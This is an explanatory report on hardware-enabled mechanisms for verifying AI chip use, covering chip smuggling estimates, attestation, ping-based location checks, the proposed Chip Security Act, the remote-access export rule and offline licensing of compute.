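# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for verifying how AI chips are used

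## What chip-level checks are for and what they are built from

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features in or attached to an AI chip that report or restrict the chip's use. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are data-center graphics processors (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones. Researchers and officials have proposed using HEMs to enforce export controls, which limit who may buy advanced chips abroad, and to verify agreements between states about AI development.

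*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, 2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help with policies such as usage restrictions and compliance checks. This definition includes both a chip that only identifies its own firmware (the low-level software, signed by the manufacturer, that runs on the chip) and a chip that stops working when its license expires.

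### Why chips are a practical point of control

A chip can't simply be copied, unlike a file containing a trained AI model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone the chips. It is quantifiable, because it can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run. So few firms can make advanced chips that a feature added by one or two of them would reach much of the world's supply, though Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

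Some laws already depend on training compute, such as the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check those figures.

Interest in hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) extends well beyond export-control specialists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. It describes HEMs that can let compute providers monitor who is running what, where, and how much, and others that enforce requirements, for example by blocking or halting a job that fails an authentication process. It names engineering and integration as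 the main barrier, and says that successful mechanisms "could play a unique role in verifying compliance", including compliance with international agreements. It also calls for research on tracking where AI hardware goes, legally and illegally.

The update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), changes who gets the information. In the 2025 text, it was the compute provider, the company running the data center. The 2026 text describes trustworthy statements that regulators, auditors and the other parties to an international agreement can rely on, "given trusted hardware". Meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. Both documents set research priorities, so they are good evidence that many experts want this work done but little evidence of whether it will succeed.

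### Export controls and smuggling

US export controls on AI chips work through licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds, and exporters need a license to ship chips above them to certain countries. The first broad controls on advanced chips for China came in October 2022, and BIS tightened them a year later. Policy has gone back and forth since. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, Commerce added a license requirement in April 2025 for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and lifted the restrictions in July. President Trump then announced plans to allow sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, with a 25 percent export tax, according to *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*. The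 newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores license requirements for three country groups, one of which includes China, and adds new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. The rule also covers chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the aim is to prevent the use of remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

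Officials decide whether to grant an export license by assessing the buyer at the time of sale. Once a chip has left the country, neither exporters nor Commerce officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds it, according to the CNAS paper. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, a government blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. In one case that CNAS cites, a smuggler created a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid is usually called diversion.

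Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). But he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The supply chain he described makes the two statements easier to reconcile. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into systems and supply those to data centers and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). The company that pays Nvidia is therefore often not the one that ends up with the chips.

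Huang gave no total. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers had brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip.) The median estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The analysts reached the figure from two directions:

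- **Diversion.** They listed the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, close to 300,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted the list for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody detected. Median: 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one moves, using journalists' interviews with the sellers, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. Median: 700,000.

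They then blended the two, giving more weight to the diversion side.

Both halves of the estimate have weaknesses. The detection rate is a guess, somewhere between 10 and 80 percent, and the total varies widely with it. Two cases supply about nine-tenths of the listed chips. One involves the server maker Super Micro. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged three men tied to the company, including a co-founder, in March 2026. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company to which Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025. Huang told the senators that inspections had left the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", but he also said he believed the company had not diverted chips. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none by letting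 its figure fall to zero.

Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of them share a source. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000 smuggled chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch's resale model also borrows from the CNAS model. Trade statistics are a more independent check. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Shipment-level evidence is much more limited. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Large-scale smuggling is well supported, but its exact size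 is uncertain, and chips that could report their own location would help to determine it.

### How a chip makes a statement that others can check

The basic tool is the digital signature. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The signer uses the private key to turn a message *m* into a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can confirm that *s* matches *m*, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid *s* without the private key. A HEM builds on this in five steps.

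1. **A secret key fixed in the chip.** During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, stored where ordinary software cannot read it. The manufacturer issues a certificate linking the matching public key to that particular chip.
2. **Signed firmware.** The manufacturer signs every firmware release with a different private key, one that never leaves the company. The chip stores the public half.
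3. **Secure boot.** When the chip powers on, a small program in permanent memory checks the firmware's signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection also blocks old releases with known flaws. According to CNAS, Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already have similar features.
4. **Attestation.** A verifier sends the chip a random number *n*. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint *h* of its loaded firmware and replies with *h* and Sign(private key, *n* and *h*). The verifier checks the signature and compares *h* with a list of approved releases. Because *n* is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless.
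5. **A trusted execution environment.** This is a protected part of the processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It lets the chip sign statements about a computation, such as how much work it involved, without exposing the data or the model.

A valid reply proves that something holding the chip's private key signed a fresh message. It does not prove that the firmware is free of bugs, and by itself it does not show where the chip is. The check also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can produce valid replies on an ordinary computer.

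Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are already used in everyday products, according to the CNAS paper. Apple's iPhone uses them to keep unauthorized applications off the device. Google uses them to verify remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. Many video games rely on a trusted platform module, a small security device in the player's computer, to prevent cheating. Google's case is the easiest of these because Google owns the chips, controls the building and wants the check to work. Phones and games are closer to export control, since the person holding the device may be the one trying to defeat the check. But a stolen AI cluster is worth far more to an attacker than winning a game. CNAS cautions that commercial HEMs do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and that the protections on Nvidia's H100 do not either.

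### Three questions and two settings

A verifier may want to know where a chip is, what it is doing, or whether it has permission to run. Timing a chip's signed reply can help locate it, which is the focus of the US Chip Security Act. Counters for operations, memory traffic and power use can help show what the chip is doing. Licensing schemes, such as those that CNAS and the research organization RAND have proposed, address permission.

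A check that answers one question may not help with another. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could pass every location check. Even a perfect count of operations would not identify the customer, so enforcing the new remote-access rule would still require the cloud provider's records.

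In export control, the seller's government has to trust the device, while the buyer only has to accept it and may even benefit from it. CNAS argues that today's blanket license requirements give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers, and that well-designed HEMs could reduce that risk by allowing narrower controls. A treaty is harder because both sides have to trust the same device. The country that did not make the chip may fear a hidden function that leaks its secrets. This fear has a precedent in the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a security device but which had a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. The country that made the chip may fear that the other side has tampered with it. FlexHEG, a proposed add-on that would check a chip's work against agreed rules, is meant to address both fears.

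A treaty also needs more complete coverage than export enforcement, which gains something from every smuggled chip it finds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses a kind of agreement in which the parties set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and must then verify all the computing power above it. One large undeclared data center could defeat the purpose of such an agreement.

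### Who might try to defeat the check

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who holds the chip. A careless owner skips firmware updates, or moves some servers to another site and forgets to report it. Ordinary attestation can detect the outdated firmware, and a location check can detect the move.

A smuggler has physical control of the machine, so they can cut its network connection, change the server's software, or stage an inspection, as in the Malaysian case. But smugglers work for profit, so a defense may be enough if breaking it costs more than the chip is worth. CNAS applies this reasoning to tamper-resistant enclosures, which can deter an attacker if opening one is expensive or risks destroying the chip.

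A state with a chip laboratory can open a chip's package, study the circuits, and measure tiny changes in power use to work out the secret key. If every chip has its own key, each extraction compromises one chip. A flaw in the shared firmware is worse, because finding it once may compromise the whole product line.

Ansari similarly distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, but need not be tamper-proof. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites. The standard is sensible for a treaty that gives inspectors access to declared data centers, but much less useful against smuggling, because nobody inspects a chip in a hidden warehouse. For smuggled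 chips, the warning sign has to be a missing or implausible reply.

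## Checking where an exported chip is

Ping-based location verification is the main proposal for finding out where an exported chip has gone. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. The procedure adds a clock to the signed exchange used in attestation:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
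3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance that could separate it from the chip.

The chip can't sign a number it hasn't received, so its owner can't prepare a reply and send it early. Other landmark servers can repeat the exchange, which narrows the chip's position to the area where all the distance limits overlap.

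### What a fast reply proves

Suppose the whole exchange takes a time *t*, and *v* is the fastest speed at which a signal can travel. The signal covers the distance *d* between server and chip twice, so 2*d* can be at most *v* × *t*. Therefore:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond (ms). If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 3 ms after sending a request, the chip is within 300 × 3 / 2 = 450 km. Signals in optical fiber travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so the limit over fiber is about 300 km. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, could not reply that fast, because the 5,000 km round trip would take at least 17 ms at light speed and about 25 ms through fiber.

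A real exchange takes longer than the signal's travel time. The chip takes time to compute the signature, cables don't run in straight lines, and traffic queues at routers. A smuggler can also delay the reply on purpose. Each delay lengthens *t* and so raises the distance limit, which means a chip in Shenzhen can look farther from Kuala Lumpur than it is, but can't look nearer. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that with a fast enough reply, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

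This protection works only if *v* is a true physical limit. A verifier could get a tighter estimate by setting *v* to the ordinary speed of internet traffic, but an unusually direct private line would then make a distant chip look close. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne (IAPS, 2024), raised this problem.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 20 ms to answer because its connection is congested, the check can only place it within a 3,000 km radius, which includes much of southern China. The check therefore can't rule out that the chip is in China, even though its owner has done nothing wrong.

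Even a fast reply gives only a rough position. A 3 ms reply places the chip within 450 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes Singapore and part of Sumatra, so the chip may not be in Malaysia. But the reply does prove that the chip is not in China, which is mostly what an export-control officer needs to know. Brass and Aarne treat ruling out restricted countries and locating a chip anywhere in the world as separate problems. They think regulators should probably add a check for the first as soon as possible, while the second still raises unsolved difficulties. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Where China is only 150 km from the landmark server, the whole exchange has to finish within 1 ms.

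Brass and Aarne estimate that delay-based methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for legislation on the subject, gives a median error of about 60 miles and calls that enough to identify the country with nearly perfect accuracy. The median is weak support for that claim because half of the estimates have larger errors, and the large errors are the ones that matter near a border.

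### Why GPS is a poor substitute

GPS is far more precise, usually to within 3 to 100 meters. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust a device held by the person under suspicion. According to Brass and Aarne, someone can fake GPS signals for as little as $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that real signals also penetrate data center walls poorly.

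Methods that infer a chip's position from nearby cell towers, wifi routers or internet addresses have a similar weakness, because they depend on infrastructure that the chip's owner can manipulate. They would also typically require at least an antenna on the chip, whereas a ping check probably needs no new hardware.

### The CSET assessment

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University, published a more cautious assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026. In it, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They looked at physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes both GPS and pings.

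Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

The team then simulated how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, would find per dollar. Across more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more than pings. That result is strong within the model, but it depends on assumptions about how smugglers would behave, and no regulator yet uses pings to enforce export controls. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

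Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, reached broadly similar conclusions. They rated methods that regulators could introduce in about a year:

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
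| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Asking the owner to return random chips at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing replies to landmark servers | Novel | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they conflict with CSET's on one point. CSET found mail-in inspections, which seem similar to random returns, too insecure to recommend.

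On-site inspection may not deserve its high rating when the inspectors are careless. According to Avellar and Grunewald, prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case allege that the defendants staged non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers would have counted every server as present. A dummy server can't sign a random number, so a ping would have exposed the replicas unless the smugglers had also obtained the real chips' keys.

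Pings and inspections therefore work better together. CSET recommends a central ping system for routine checks, with inspectors following up the leads.

CSET also wants a single entity to know each chip's intended location and to check it, even after several resales, because each time a chip changes hands, it becomes easier to lose track of who has to report it missing. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in checking on its own customers.

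CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, rather than mandate pings from the start, and decide after a testing period whether to require a particular method. It concludes that location verification would generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, but that it has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

### What it would cost

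In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two assessments probably differ because they include different things. Writing the software and running some servers are cheap, but keeping a record of every chip through several resales, certifying an operator and sending inspectors to suspicious sites all take staff.

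The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to administer the bill, which would require location checks. At an average of $240,000 each per year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This figure covers rule-writing, license applications, reports to Congress and the search for unlicensed exporters. It is twelve times the upper limit that Brass and Aarne gave for the cost of the technology, but still small compared with the value of the chips. The bigger constraint may be whether BIS has enough investigators to act on what the system finds.

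### How the check fails, and an attempt to repair it

As with any attestation, the most serious weakness is that the private key could be stolen. An attacker with the key could run the chip elsewhere and leave another device at the approved address, which would answer the pings with the correct timing and signature.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to remove the dependence on a stored key by identifying a chip from the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. Many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and a program records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. A random starting number, or seed, determines which parts take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the sale, the manufacturer records a chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later,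 a landmark server sends one of those seeds, compares the answer with the record and times the reply.

The researchers tested the fingerprints on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider. They ran each chip 10 times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests. The closest match in the record belonged to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. When the researchers used the better match of two test runs, accuracy rose to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval starting at 98.5 percent. In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

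These are good results for a first attempt, but the experiment covered only 24 chips, and a regulator would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel also don't know whether a fingerprint survives transport, changes in temperature or years of use. Recording enough seeds could be slow. At the experiment's pace of eight 2.9-second runs per seed, recording enough to use a new one every day for five years would take about 12 hours per chip before sale.

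Timing is a harder problem. The experiment tested whether the program could identify a chip, not locate one. A signature takes little time, but a fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds. An owner who could make that calculation just 1 percent faster would save 29 ms, more than enough for a signal to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. Tee and Happel say that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up or simulate the calculation. Until someone shows that this is impossible, fingerprinting could help confirm which chip is answering but could not safely replace the fast signed reply.

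A smuggler can also evade the check without a laboratory, by disconnecting the chip so that it never answers. Silence alone doesn't show that a chip was smuggled, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse doesn't answer either. Avellar and Grunewald note that pings offer little visibility before the buyer installs the chip. Silence can still be a useful lead if someone has a record of who bought the chip and when it should have come online. The system can't cover older chips that lack attestation, because they can't sign a trustworthy reply. Regulators would have to rely on inspections and paperwork for those chips.

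### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), would make some form of location check a condition of export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. In spite of the name, the mechanism need not be inside the chip. The permitted methods appear in full in a later version of the bill, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June:

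- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the US, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable (here "attestation" means a company's statement, and the chip signs nothing);
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
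- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce would choose among these, so the Act could pass without any chip having to respond to a ping. Under the June version, Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. That version says it does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

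The committee's version gives Commerce more time than the bill's original text did. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
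| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so if appropriate | Commerce "may" do so, within two years of finishing the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until four years after the Act becomes law. Rehman says she has no legal training, but another of her criticisms follows directly from the Act's wording, which calls for "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

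The reporting rule may matter more than the deadlines. Under the March text, companies would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. A chip that stops responding would then give investigators a lead. The June version weakens this to a requirement that the final rule "may include." Both versions let Commerce decide whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. CSET's design depends on someone having that information, because a ping is of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know where the chip is supposed to be.

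The findings in the *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025) suggest that better detection could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. But the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of license denials. It also expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

The Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill Congress passes almost every year. In July 2026, the news item *Tech* (2026) cited multiple sources saying the Chip Security Act would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's version. The matter was still under negotiation in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. If the committee's deadlines survive and the bill becomes law that month, Commerce will have until December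 2027 to impose the first requirement.

### Is it feasible?

The committee text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If Commerce accepted the argument that pings were not ready, it could rely on audits and company statements instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the technical details with him in private, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays the remark from his interview with MIT Technology Review, published on November 12.

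Foster supports the bill and says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. But his account fits Nvidia's public statement, reported by Transformer, that its GPUs can already gather the telemetry (automatic status data) such a system would use. The association is right that the method is largely untested in export enforcement, which is a good reason for the testing period CSET proposes but a much weaker one for calling the method infeasible.

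*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues more broadly that real-time tracking can't work at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. It is right about context, since Chinese developers use chips in Southeast Asia remotely. Its objection to real-time tracking is less persuasive, because checking that a chip is not in China doesn't require following it in real time.

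In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, for customers to monitor the performance of their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could also indicate which country the chips are in, but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. On November 30, 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's account appeared, Nvidia decided to require cloud firms outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence.

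The decision makes it harder to argue that collecting location data from customers abroad is impractical. It would apply to a company like Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider that Nvidia stopped supplying, but probably not to a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud firm. It also leaves the monitoring with the seller, whereas CSET wants an independent operator. Software designed to help customers manage their own chips also resembles the inventory tools that CSET found too insecure for enforcement. For the location data to be reliable when a customer wants to deceive Nvidia, it would need to come from something the customer can't easily alter, such as a signed reply timed by an independent server.

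## Reporting, licensing and limiting what a chip does

Location checks can't detect remote use. To detect it, an official has to know who is renting a chip and how much computing power they receive. US export rules have depended on both since November 19, 2026.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the seller knows they will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5, which includes China). The rule also applies if the data center serves a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, and the data center can be anywhere. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a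 seller can't avoid the rule by not asking whom the data center serves.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Sites count together toward the threshold if they share work over a network as a single system.

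The rule also applies after the sale. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt.

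To enforce this, BIS needs to know who the customer is, who owns the customer, how many chips it uses and what it uses them for. The rule requires companies to find out most of that information about their customers. Ansari rates cloud providers' records as usable now, because providers already track chip-hours, chip types and network layout for billing. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a Chinese developer could rent 500 H100s from each of two unconnected providers and stay under the threshold at both. The records also come from a company that earns money from the customer. Chips could provide an independent check on the amount of computing and, to some extent, on its purpose, though not on the customer's identity.

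### Signed records of use

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip could report its own activity. Their paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers. The basic procedure, which they call compute accounting, would work like this:

1. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or another indicator of computing activity.
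2. A trusted execution environment collects the readings, and the chip signs them as it would in attestation.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the readings with what the developer declared.

Much of the counting hardware already exists. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who can access the firmware can also access the counters. They might be good enough if a cloud provider is cooperative, but they would be weak evidence if a chip's owner wanted to cheat.

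Secure metering would take much longer. Ansari cites *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024), in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms fully. They estimate that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A project that began today might therefore not cover most of the world's computing power until the early to mid-2030s.

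A regulator can learn little about a large training run from the meter on one chip, even if the meter is accurate. A chip capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days. The regulator therefore has to know which chips worked together, or a developer could hand over the records of only some of them.

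This is hard because few parts of a data center can observe the whole network. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that a server's main processor can detect only its own connections, and a network switch only the devices attached to it. Management software shows the full layout, but the operator controls it and could tamper with it. One possible solution is to encrypt all traffic leaving each chip. Chips could then exchange data only if they had the right keys, and whoever issued the keys would know which chips could form a cluster. The H100 already has dedicated hardware that encrypts traffic to its host computer. O'Gara and colleagues expected the faster direct links between GPUs to need similar hardware, and noted that chipmakers have a commercial reason to add it, since encryption also protects customers' models from theft.

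The purpose of the work is harder still to verify. Large training runs have recognizable patterns, such as thousands of chips running steadily near full speed and exchanging data at regular intervals. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. This is useful for cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on users trying to fool them. A user could add irrelevant calculations to disguise the pattern, or divide the work among several providers.

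Checking whether a developer used a prohibited dataset or ran a required safety test requires knowing the content of the work. Ansari cites an assessment by Lennart Heim and colleagues that such detailed checks are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". Trusted execution environments may eventually make them possible, but Ansari still classes this use as needing research and development. This is a problem for the remote-access rule, because a company could falsely describe a language model as a recommender system. Usage patterns might raise suspicion, but an investigator would probably need to see the code to be sure.

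### Offline licensing

Usage records let a regulator see what a chip has done, while a license can stop the chip from continuing. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed two such restrictions, offline licensing and the "fixed set". Kulp and his colleagues were looking for features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls, so they saw the restrictions partly as a way to allow more sales.

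Under offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable permit that covers a set amount of computation:

1. A regulator, or a company acting for one, writes a license that names a particular chip and an amount of computation, and signs it with a private key.
2. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware, and confirms that nobody has used the license before.
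4. A counter on the chip subtracts each operation from the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new license.

Take the same chip, which performs 10^15 FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization. It uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP of its allowance every second. A license for 10^21 FLOP therefore lasts:

10^21 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

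The chip then stops until the owner renews the license. The license limits computation, not time, so it lasts 58 days if the chip is idle half the time. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip would slow to 1 percent of its performance instead of stopping. At that speed, the next 10^21 FLOP would take almost eight years.

Offline licensing limits a chip even if a smuggler disconnects it to avoid location checks. A disconnected chip can't renew its license, so it stops once it uses up its remaining allowance. But if someone diverted 10,000 chips that each had a new 10^21 FLOP license, the chips could still perform 10^25 FLOP in total before they stopped. Licenses one-tenth the size would cut that to 10^24 FLOP, but honest owners would have to renew every three days.

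To support licensing, a chip needs a counter that its owner can't reset, a protected copy of the issuer's public key, and a circuit that blocks or slows the chip's work when the counter runs out. Ansari notes that RAND compared the idea to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets customers pay to activate features already in a processor. Existing attestation features could support an early version, but Ansari judges that a version able to resist attacks by a state would need research and development.

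Ansari describes a more secure design by the researcher James Petrie. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which controls a piece of essential circuitry. Before accepting a license, a block generates a random number that the license must include, so an old license can't be reused. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block will be too few once designers add protection against power analysis and voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances in the power supply that can make a circuit skip a check. Doubling or tripling the total would still be acceptable, since it would come to at most 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

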